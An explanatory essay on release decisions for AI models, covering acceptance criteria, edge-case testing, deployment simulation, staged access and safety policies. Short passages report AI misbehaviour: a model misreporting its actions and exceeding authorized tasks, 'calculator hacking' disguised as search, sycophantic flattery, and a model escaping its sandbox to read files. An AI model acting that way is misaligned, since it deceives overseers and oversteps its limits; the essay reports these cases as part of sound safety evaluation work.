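# Deciding when an AI model is safe enough to release to selected users: acceptance criteria, edge-case tests, sampled review and staged access

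## What is being decided when a developer calls a model safe enough?

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide whether to let people use it. The decision is partly commercial and partly about whether the model does its work well. A large part concerns safety, such as how the model responds when someone asks for help with a crime, or describes chest pain and asks whether seeing a doctor can wait until Monday. People ask language models questions that nobody listed in advance, and the same question can get a different answer the next day, so no amount of testing can show that a model will never answer badly. But a developer can decide how much bad behaviour of a given kind it will accept, gather evidence that the model stays under that amount, and let users in a few at a time while the evidence is still limited.

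The *candidate model* is the version being considered for release. Many developers first open it to selected users and study what happens. They call this stage an alpha, a beta, a pilot or a research preview, and *feedback programme* here covers all of these. *Staged release* means opening access to successively larger groups, with a decision before each step. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave a model for finding security flaws to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

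Earlier releases were staged differently. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news or impersonation. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out nine months after the first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that the company had found minimal evidence of misuse by then. OpenAI limited the size of the model it released, but anyone could download a version once it was out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that this approach set off a debate and still has advocates. Google instead limited who could use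 its model. In May 2022 it announced AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its LaMDA 2 chatbot, which thousands of employees had already tested. Quartz reported that selected academics, researchers and policymakers would be invited next. By August members of the public could ask for access, and SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) described a gradual opening to small groups in the United States. Users rated each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google (2022) wrote that its protections had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it". Deborah Raji, a researcher who specialises in auditing AI models, objected that such a controlled preview gave a skewed picture because Google decided which prompts to allow. She had a point, since one of the three demos would only talk about dogs.

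### A metric, a limit and an acceptance criterion

In an invented example, a developer offers a new general assistant to 2,000 volunteers, who hold 100,000 conversations with it in four weeks. Full release would bring 10 million conversations a month. In both settings, 2% of conversations are high-stakes health conversations, in which a wrong answer could seriously harm someone, such as when a parent asks whether a newborn's fever needs a doctor or a user asks how many painkillers are too many. The developer has decided that serious failures must stay below 1 in 1,000 of these health conversations. To keep the arithmetic simple, each conversation counts as one response to judge.

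People in the field use "metric", "limit" and "criterion" loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Here is one sentence of each kind about the same behaviour:

- Metric: the failure rate is the share of high-stakes health conversations in which the assistant's answer could seriously harm a person who relies on it.
- Limit: that share must stay below 1 in 1,000.
- Acceptance criterion: the candidate goes to the volunteers only if, on test conversations that the developer chose beforehand, the upper confidence bound on that share is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

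Only the acceptance criterion ties a decision to a result the developer can obtain. A metric alone doesn't commit the developer to any decision. The limit sets how much failure is tolerable, but it applies to the true failure rate, which nobody can observe. The developer has to set the criterion before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever condition the candidate meets.

The *upper confidence bound* in the third sentence is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. If the candidate fails once in 2,000 test conversations, its measured rate is 0.5 in 1,000, well under the limit. But a model with a much worse true rate could easily have failed only once in the same test. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about 2.4 in 1,000, so the candidate does not meet the criterion. To meet it, a developer needs a *safety margin*,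 a gap between the measured result and the limit that allows for measurement error and later change.

Many tests used in practice have a metric but no acceptance criterion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) distinguished blocking evaluations, which can stop a launch, from tests of hallucination (confident invention of facts) and deception, which the company had mostly used to track progress. A launch can go ahead despite a bad score on a test used only for tracking. OpenAI said in the same post that it would start treating hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch.

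In the same example, the feedback programme contains 2,000 high-stakes health conversations (2% of 100,000) and a month of full release contains 200,000. A model exactly at the limit would therefore fail about twice in the programme and about 200 times a month after full release. The developer has to make its decision based on the smaller number, and two bad answers in four weeks are easy to miss or put down to bad luck.

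### Two decisions that share a phrase

"Reaching a threshold" can mean that a model has proved either dangerous or good enough to release. Reports about AI companies use the phrase in both senses, sometimes about the same product line in the same month.

A *capability threshold* marks a dangerous ability. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two such thresholds. Its 2025 update defines High capability as the power to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the power to introduce unprecedented new ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Google has "Critical Capability Levels", some for misuse by people and some for deceptive alignment,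 the possibility that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Companies' policies have much in common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists shared features including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate what they can do.

Capability testers try to find the most a model can do, using the best tools and removing its protections if necessary. Behavioural testers measure what the model does, and how often, when people use the version to be released. A developer takes on new obligations when its model crosses a capability threshold, and fulfils an existing one when the model meets a behavioural criterion.

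OpenAI made both decisions within a month in 2026, clearing a model with an alarming capability rating for release and shelving its successor over its conduct. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also judged the safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities going first to a small group of alpha testers. At the end of the month it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the newer model had misreported what it had done in some tests, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", a remark also reported by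 Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The decisions do affect each other. Once OpenAI had found that Astra could break into well-protected systems, whether it would refuse to do so mattered much more, and the case for release rested partly on a measurement of its behaviour. On a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In the invented case, only the behavioural decision arises, because the assistant can clearly discuss chest pain and the developer needs to know how often it does so badly.

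### The usual order of steps

Developers describe the process in different words. In 2025 OpenAI listed "offline evaluations", "spot checks", "safety evaluations" and "small scale A/B tests". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work by whether the model is running in research, in deployment inside the company, or outside it. The steps overlap, and a developer that finds a fault repeats some of them. Still, most of what developers describe fits one rough sequence.

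The decision begins with the acceptance criteria. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for such criteria, for large-scale risks. Writing them down before any testing brings out disagreements that would otherwise surface at the worst moment. For example, two doctors may disagree about whether telling the parent of a feverish newborn to "keep an eye on it" is a serious failure, and the developer needs an answer before it starts counting failures.

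The developer then tests edge cases, which are inputs that are unusual or lie near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. These tests can show whether the candidate breaks a rule when someone pushes it, which written criteria alone cannot show. For the health assistant, a tester might ask about a maximum dose while hinting at a wish to die, or ask the same thing as a nurse with a legitimate reason. The nurse's question checks for a *false refusal*, in which the model refuses a request it should have answered. An assistant that refused every health question would never give dangerous advice, but it would be useless. OpenAI's blocking evaluations in 2025 dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company also tested answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health.

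Edge-case tests are a poor guide to how often a model will fail in ordinary use. If a candidate model fails 30 of 100 prompts that testers made as hard as they could, users might run into the problem every hour or once in a decade. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release evaluations cover too little and do not represent ordinary use, and that models can generally recognise them as tests.

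The next step is therefore to estimate failure rates on realistic conversations. In *deployment simulation*, the developer takes real past conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. The developer then counts the failures to get a rate. The method can also reveal faults that no tester thought to look for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. OpenAI found that auditing simulated conversations would have exposed this behaviour before release. It also said the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so edge-case tests are still needed for very rare, severe failures.

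At that scale, most graders (the people or models that judge whether a response broke a rule) are models, and they mainly check for the kinds of failure that someone has described to them. People reading a sample of responses can notice when the grader is wrong, or when a response is bad in a way no rule covers. *Sampled impact review* is the planned version of this, weighted towards the outputs that could do most harm. OpenAI got a warning from a similar kind of review in April 2025. Its offline tests of an update to GPT-4o generally looked good, but some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update. Its deployment tests had not measured sycophancy, and the update turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger.

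Tests before release use conversations that testers wrote or that users had with an older model. In a limited release, people react to the candidate itself. They argue with it, come back the next day, and may trust it with questions they would not have asked its predecessor. OpenAI lists this mismatch among the limitations of its simulations. A volunteer can also report what happened after the conversation, such as that she took the advice and stayed at home, which a transcript would not show. How much of this a developer learns depends on the form of the release. The A/B tests OpenAI described give a small share of users the new model and compare aggregate figures such as thumbs up and thumbs down. The opt-in alpha phase OpenAI proposed after the sycophancy episode would let the company hear directly from people who want to give feedback.

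After the programme, the developer widens access, keeps it the same, or withdraws the model. Widening access also tests the model, because some failures are too rare to show up in a small group's conversations. In the invented case, a serious failure that occurs in 1 of every 20,000 high-stakes health conversations would probably not appear in the volunteers' 2,000 such conversations, but would appear about ten times in the first month of full release.

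A developer can withdraw a model only while it controls the copies. OpenAI needed around 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to the previous GPT-4o. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that Stability AI also began with hosted access when it introduced its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model's weights, the files needed to run it, leaked 12 days later. After that, the company could no longer withdraw the model.

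## How is the acceptance criterion chosen?

The developer in the invented example decided that serious failures must stay below 1 in 1,000 high-stakes health conversations. It could have chosen a different number or a different kind of criterion, such as requiring the new assistant to do no worse than the current one, to answer a list of dangerous questions without a serious failure, or to keep the total harm expected in a month below some amount. A candidate can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

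### Rates, comparisons and lists

An absolute limit on the failure rate is the easiest criterion to explain to the people who bear the risk. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, full release would lead to at most about 200 serious failures a month, and anyone can judge whether that is too many.

The limit's effect depends on which conversations it covers, though. Suppose the developer had applied the same limit of 1 in 1,000 to all conversations together. A candidate that gave dangerous answers in 4% of high-stakes health conversations and never failed elsewhere would pass, because those conversations make up only 2% of the total and its overall rate would be 0.8 in 1,000. It would then give 8,000 dangerous answers a month. The limit also needs a justification, and so far the developer in the example has simply picked a number.

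Comparing the new assistant with the one in use avoids having to decide what failure rate is acceptable in the abstract. If the new assistant fails no more often than the old one, releasing it doesn't make the average conversation more dangerous. An absolute limit can keep the worse model in service. If the old assistant fails 3 times in 1,000 and the new one 1.1 times, a strict limit of 1 in 1,000 blocks the new one. Comparisons are also easier to measure. Both models can answer the same test conversations and the same graders can judge them, so a grader who is too lenient will probably be lenient with both.

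If each candidate is compared only with the model it replaces, the assistant can become much less safe over many releases. No test can show that two models are exactly equal, so the developer has to allow some tolerance. Suppose the first model fails in 0.5 of every 1,000 health conversations, and the developer accepts any successor that is at most 10% worse than the model it replaces. If each release uses the whole allowance, the seventh successor fails in 0.97 of every 1,000 and the eighth in 1.07, more than double the original rate, even though every release passed. The same decline can happen unintentionally under a rule of "no significant difference" if the test is too small to detect a 10% difference. Real models get better as well as worse, so a steady decline is the worst case, but the criterion doesn't prevent it. The developer can prevent it by comparing every candidate with the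 same earlier model, or by keeping an absolute limit on the failure rate.

A developer may consider some mistakes unacceptable even once. For these, it writes a fixed list of perhaps 200 prompts and requires the candidate to answer all of them without a serious failure. The health list would include a prompt from someone who hints at wanting to die and asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller. Whenever the assistant gives a real user a dangerous answer, the developer can add that question to the list to catch the same mistake in later models. The test takes little work to run, and the result can be understood without statistics.

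Passing all 200 prompts does not show that a model's failure rate is within the limit. The prompts aren't a random sample of health conversations, and even if they were, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.5%, or 15 times the limit. Results also vary by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A candidate that fails each prompt once in 1,000 tries has an 18% chance of failing at least once in a single pass through the list. If the developer then ran the list again, the same model would probably pass. The developer therefore has to set the number of runs, as well as the prompts, before testing.

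Test results can also depend on wording. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier research in which small changes of syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. If a developer trains a model until it passes tests on 200 exact wordings, the model may still fail when someone rephrases one of them.

### Expected harm

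A limit on expected harm takes account of how bad each failure is and how many people will use the model, which the other criteria leave out. For each type of failure, the developer multiplies the number of conversations by the failure rate and by the severity of one failure, then adds up the results:

$$H = \sum_i N_i \times p_i \times s_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of conversations a month in which failure type $i$ could happen, $p_i$ is the failure rate in those conversations, and $s_i$ is the harm one such failure does, in whatever units the developer chooses. If the developer will tolerate at most $H_{max}$, it can work backwards to the highest acceptable rate for any one type $j$:

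$$p_j^{max} = \frac{H_{max} - \text{expected harm from all other types}}{N_j \times s_j}$$

In the example, a needless refusal of a health question counts as 1 point of harm, a dangerous answer counts as 100, and the developer tolerates 24,000 points a month. The assistant needlessly refuses in 2% of the 200,000 high-stakes health conversations, which uses up 4,000 points and leaves 20,000 for dangerous answers. At 100 points each, that allows at most 200 dangerous answers in 200,000 conversations, or 1 in 1,000.

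The developer can now justify the limit, but the justification is only as good as its inputs. If a dangerous answer counts as 1,000 points instead of 100, the maximum rate falls to 1 in 10,000, and two sensible people could easily disagree by that much. The weights in the example also imply that 10,000 needless refusals are as bad as 100 dangerous answers, a judgment that no experiment can settle.

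The maximum acceptable rate of dangerous answers falls as use of the assistant grows. If use doubles, needless refusals use up 8,000 points, the budget for dangerous answers shrinks to 16,000, and the maximum rate drops to 0.4 in 1,000. An acceptable model can therefore become unacceptable just because it is used more. The feedback programme has only 2,000 high-stakes health conversations, so the same 24,000 points would permit dangerous answers in about 12% of them. No volunteer should have to accept that risk because the group is small. The developer therefore needs a limit on the rate, to protect each person, as well as a limit on the total.

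### Why refusals need a limit of their own

An assistant that refused every health question would meet an absolute limit on dangerous answers, do no worse than its predecessor and pass any list of dangerous prompts. It would fail the expected-harm limit, but only because the developer counted refusals as harm. At 200,000 refusals a month, they would add 200,000 points to its expected harm.

In practice the developer will face a less extreme version of this choice, since making a model more cautious is often the quickest way to reduce dangerous answers. Suppose extra training cuts the rate of dangerous answers from 1.5 to 0.8 in 1,000 but raises false refusals from 2% to 15%. Each month, 140 fewer people get a dangerous answer, but the model wrongly turns away 26,000 more people. Most of those turned away will look elsewhere or ring a doctor. A few will do nothing about a symptom that needed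 attention, and they will not be included in the count of dangerous answers.

To address this, the developer might add a second criterion that the candidate refuse no more than 3% of the health questions it should answer. It would release the candidate only if it met both limits. The more cautious model above would then fail, and the developer would have to find a way to make the answers safer without causing more needless refusals.

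### Safety margins and the European Code of Practice

Once the developer has a limit, it must decide how far below that limit the test results have to be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists what this safety margin should cover. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its part on safety and security for the European Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an unofficial online copy of that part.

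Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a model provider identifies the systemic risks its model poses and defines tiers for each. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though they may also take into account how it tends to behave. At least one tier must be beyond any the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the provider can use another criterion, but the Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider must also justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable.

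The margin comes in when the provider compares its model with the tiers. It has to allow for uncertainty about:

- the source of the risk, since a model may become more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, since testers may have failed to bring out everything the model can do;
- the protections, since people may find ways round them or switch them off.

The health assistant has the same three problems. The assessment may be wrong because graders miss some failures. If they catch only four in five, an apparent rate of 0.8 in 1,000 is really 1 in 1,000, so the upper confidence bound has to be below 0.8. The risk may also grow after release, as users ask harder questions than the testers thought of. If the developer also allows for a failure rate a quarter higher in real use, the bound has to be below 0.64. And if the assistant depends on a filter to block dangerous answers,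 the developer has to allow for the filter working less well than it did in tests. These allowances are partly guesswork. Recording each one separately lets the developer replace guesses with measurements as they become available.

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and then repeat the assessment. The protections listed in the Code include staged access.

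Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain why the risks are acceptable and what margins it used, in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models. The report must also describe how the provider made the decision, whether anyone outside the company had a say, and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. Any developer could usefully state such conditions. For example, the health assistant's developer might write that its decision assumes high-stakes health conversations are about 2% of use, and that it will reconsider if the share reaches 4%.

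The Code has its own version of "no worse than the model in use". A provider can skip some obligations if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through a full assessment of its own. This requirement seems intended to limit the drift that could build up if a provider compared each model only with the one before. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability only if they don't materially increase the risk. If the reference model is later found to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or meet the obligations it skipped.

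The Code gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable. Providers set their own tolerance and justify it, so two companies could comply while accepting quite different amounts of risk. Providers can also estimate risk with a label such as "moderate" instead of a number.

It also covers only systemic risks, which have to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. An assistant that occasionally gives a parent bad advice about a fever probably doesn't pose a systemic risk, so its developer would be using the method voluntarily.

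### A number set by an authority

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, think a public authority, not the developer, should set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs for which it must hold. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system would get a certificate only if the bound didn't exceed the authority's figure. They base the proposal on aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion working hours. They point out that no major framework for regulating AI includes such a figure.

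This division of labour makes sense because how many dangerous answers society should tolerate is a question of values, and statistical skill gives no one special authority over it. Levy and Perl compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which reflects a willingness to accept some accidents so that people can get around. A certificate of this sort is also open to challenge, because someone else can test the same system against the same figure and get a different result.

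The figure would be hard to set, however. Levy and Perl concede that many uses of AI have no accident record to derive it from. An authority would also need to weigh different kinds of failure. Their formula divides the total probability of failure among conditions, such as glare or a scratched lens on a car's camera, according to how often each occurs. It works like the expected-harm formula but leaves out severity. That may be tolerable for automatic brakes, where most failures are of roughly the same kind. But a general assistant can get a film's release date wrong or miss the signs of a heart attack, and an authority could hardly treat those errors as equally serious.

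The testing half of the proposal works less well for language models. Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA, which was built for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. Testers take one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies. For each copy, they record the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If those scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), perhaps after a mathematical transformation, the testers can calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error, even if they never saw one. In an extension called gRoMA, testers repeat this for many inputs, average the results and bound the sampling error.

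Levy and Perl report that when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input text, the scores often fail the check for a normal distribution (a bell curve), even after the transformation, and the formal guarantee then no longer applies. They add that the method can still be accurate. In one exhaustive check, it estimated that a model would withstand 94.44% and 93.94% of alterations in two cases, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%. But the larger error, 0.17 percentage points or 1.7 in 1,000, exceeds the health assistant's total limit of 1 in 1,000.

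The method also tests many versions of one conversation, such as a question about a newborn's fever with different typing errors, whereas the volunteers will hold 2,000 different conversations. Levy and Perl say that a certificate guarantees nothing outside the range of inputs the authority has defined, and they exclude deliberate attacks. An authority can list glare, scratches and electronic noise for a camera, but for a general assistant it would have to define in advance what people might ask. A network that sorts pictures is either right or wrong, but somebody has to read and judge the assistant's paragraphs, so graders' mistakes would again affect the result.

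Finally, the required samples are very large. Levy and Perl bound the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that they admit is conservative. For their braking example, they propose a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence and say that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance. They don't calculate it themselves, but it comes to more than two quintillion images, even if every image gets a perfect score. For the health assistant, at 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, the same formula would require about 1.5 million conversations without a failure, while a method designed for counting rare failures would require about 3,000.

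Levy and Perl describe the braking case as a proof of concept and leave a trial on a deployed system to future work. But the better half of their idea can be used without RoMA. An authority, or an internal board that doesn't answer to the product team, could set the threshold, and testers could check whether the model meets it by counting failures in realistic conversations.

### Published grades and company policies

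Some cut-offs are already public. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has over 24,000 test prompts per language in 12 hazard categories. It grades a model by the share of its responses that break the benchmark's rules, mostly in comparison with a reference system. The last column of the table shows what the grades would mean if the reference system broke the rules in 2% of its responses, a figure chosen here only for illustration.

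| Grade | Published cut-off | With a reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of responses | Below 0.1% |

So the scheme combines a relative criterion with an absolute one for the top grade. The reference comes from the best-scoring small open-weight models. As those models improve, others must improve too to keep their grades, which is the reverse of the drift described above.

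The cut-off for "Excellent" is 1 in 1,000, the same as the health assistant's limit, but the two figures are hardly comparable. Benchmark prompts are designed to draw out bad responses, so a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 of them would probably fail less often in ordinary use. But the benchmark tests only one question and answer at a time, and its first version leaves out inaccurate medical advice, so the developer would learn almost nothing from a top grade about what the assistant says to worried parents. A model could also get a top grade by refusing everything, since only bad responses count. The benchmark's rules discourage developers from training a model to refuse whole topics, but the grade doesn't show whether a developer has done so. The graders are also models, tuned to miss as few bad responses as possible, so they flag some harmless ones. The margin of error can span more than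 one grade.

AI companies' best-known safety policies also contain thresholds, but these are for severe risks and don't help set a limit on bad health answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. One of its numerical tests is whether AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Critical Capability Levels also address severe risks.

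OpenAI's blocking evaluations come closer to everyday behaviour, but OpenAI published the results without the limits a model must meet. It reported that Astra refused forbidden cyber requests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but readers can't tell whether a refusal rate of 85% would have kept Astra from being released.

### Should the criterion bind the developer?

Setting a criterion in advance is useful only if the developer sticks to it when the result is inconvenient. The best-documented attempt is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. It was a set of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place or pause development and deployment. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause.

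In its own assessment of what had worked, Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it had put stricter safeguards into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. Anthropic is judging its own success, but the filters exist, and its account is fair evidence that a rule written early can lead a company to do safety work.

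The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. Those results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Some of the safeguards envisaged for later models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

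Competition was another reason for the rewrite. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund also say that the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

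Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a published list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that the company was giving up hard barriers to release and would rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They noted that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, doubted that Anthropic would ever really have paused, and thought it better to be honest about that than to retain a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

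Little of this counts against setting a limit for the health assistant. Anthropic's thresholds were ambiguous because it had to infer from indirect tests whether someone could build a weapon, whereas doctors can read health conversations and count the serious failures within weeks. The developer also doesn't need its competitors' cooperation to keep the rate below 1 in 1,000, although a more cautious assistant might lose it some customers. The problem with incentives still applies here, because a team that badly wants to launch can decide that "keep an eye on it" was acceptable advice for a feverish newborn after all. That is another reason to define serious failures and choose the graders beforehand.

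Early numbers are partly arbitrary. In the expected-harm calculation, a different view of severity changed the limit by a factor of ten. But the developer will accept some failure rate whether or not it writes one down, and a doctor or regulator can at least object that a written number is ten times too high. Meeting the number should not oblige the developer to launch, because experienced testers may notice a fault that no criterion covers, as they did with GPT-4o.

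Rules need revision, and Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in under three years. For an acceptance criterion, the timing of a revision matters most. Suppose the assistant's upper bound comes out at 1.2 in 1,000, which is over the limit, and the team then finds reasons why the limit should have been 1.5. The reasons may be sound, but the team found them while looking for a way to launch. It can record this candidate as having failed and use the new limit for the next one, after people with no stake in the launch have checked the reasoning.

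## Which edge cases should be tested before release?

A random sample of health conversations is mostly routine questions, so a candidate can do well on it and still fail in a rare, dangerous situation. Suppose such a situation arises in 1 of every 5,000 high-stakes health conversations and the assistant gets it wrong every time. That adds only 0.2 in 1,000 to the failure rate, well within the limit, but after full release it would mean 40 dangerous answers a month. Developers therefore write separate tests for edge cases. They can't test every one, so they have to decide where to look and what to try first.

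### Where edge cases come from

A developer can start by looking for edge cases at the boundary of each rule in its written policy on how the model should behave. If the health assistant may explain normal doses but must not help anyone take an overdose, testers can write questions that fall just on either side of that boundary. They will also find questions that the policy doesn't settle, and the developer has to clarify the rule before it can test the model against it.

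Developers can also draw test cases from past failures. A system card is the report on safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on real conversations in which its existing models had not given ideal answers. OpenAI also retried jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from earlier rounds of testing. Anthropic (2026) published case studies of misuse it had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including fraud, surveillance and influence operations, and said it had used them to strengthen its safeguards. But developers only learn of failures that someone noticed. A parent who followed bad advice would have no reason to report it if their baby recovered anyway.

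Testers can also list the people a wrong answer could hurt, and how. For a health assistant, the person at risk is often someone other than the user, such as a newborn or a grandfather with dementia. Teenage users have their own risks. OpenAI tested Astra against stricter standards for under-18s in six areas, including eating disorders, dangerous challenges and emotional reliance. A tester who looked only for forbidden requests would probably miss emotional reliance, because a lonely teenager can come to depend on an assistant without asking it for anything harmful.

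The remaining source is open-ended probing by experts, who can follow up anything odd. A paediatric nurse knows that parents describe a feverish newborn as "just sleepy", and that the sleepiness may be a warning sign. Someone who had only read the policy might not think to test that phrase. Outside testers also find problems in models that act on computers. One testing partner saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to stay in, to read files outside it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Claude Fable 5.1, rated the incident low in severity.

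### Ranking the cases

These methods soon produce more cases than anyone can test properly. The developer can rank them by how bad the harm would be, whether it could be undone, how often the situation arises and how many people one wrong answer could affect. For the health assistant, with invented figures for a month of full release, part of the list might look like this:

| Situation | Worst likely harm | Can it be undone? | Conversations a month | People at risk in each |
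|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user who hints at suicide asks for a maximum dose | Death | No | 1,000 | 1 |
| A parent asks whether a newborn's fever can wait | Death or lasting injury | Often not | 5,000 | 1 |
| A care-home manager asks how to reorganise residents' medicines | Serious injury | Sometimes | 50 | 40 |
| A nurse asks an ordinary dosing question and gets a refusal | Delay | Usually | 10,000 | 1 |

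The care-home conversations put 2,000 residents at risk, twice as many people as the conversations that hint at suicide. But ranking the cases by number of conversations would put the care home last and the nurse's question first.

A simple rule is to test every situation in which a wrong answer could kill or permanently injure someone, however rare the situation is. The developer can then use the other columns to decide how many prompts each situation gets and which less serious situations to include. This approach is simpler than scoring each column from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. With multiplication, a common nuisance can outrank a rare death, and nobody can say what a reversibility score of 3 means.

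The table also leaves out how often the assistant will get each situation wrong, because the developer doesn't know that yet. If the first round of tests shows that the assistant handles the newborn questions without trouble but constantly gets the care-home ones wrong, the developer should shift effort to the care-home questions.

### The main types

The tests should include pairs of requests that look almost identical but need different answers. If a parent writes that a three-week-old has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks whether it can wait until morning, the assistant should say to get medical help now. If the child is a three-year-old who is drinking and playing, it can usually wait. Testing both requests helps catch a model that responds to the topic but ignores the details that change the answer.

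Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index based on a similar idea. The company, which compares AI models, gives each one harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on the first. The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out areas such as manipulation and privacy, where the right response is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context. Many of the health assistant's hardest cases also depend on judgment or context. Neither parent in the example should get a refusal, so someone has to judge the advice itself, because a count of refusals wouldn't measure its quality.

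The same request can come from people with opposite aims. A man who asks which of his mother's heart tablets would be dangerous to take together is probably trying to prevent a mistake, but he could be planning to harm her. Anthropic says that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, users' intentions are often ambiguous and the appropriate response isn't always clear-cut. Graders therefore need a description of the acceptable answers to each such prompt, and there may be several. The assistant could tell the man that some heart medicines interact badly, suggest that a pharmacist check the list, and ask whether his mother has already taken something.

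With users in crisis, tone and timing matter as well as facts. Suppose a user writes that she took too many painkillers last night, feels fine now and wants to sleep it off. She needs emergency care even though she feels well, and a curt refusal to discuss overdoses could be as dangerous as reassurance. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that OpenAI's tests on mental health and self-harm measured only whether the model had violated the policy, while he cared most about whether the response helped or harmed the user. He was writing about an earlier model, but the Astra tests also mainly measure whether a response breaks OpenAI's policies. The health assistant's failure rate avoids part of this problem because it measures possible harm to the user.

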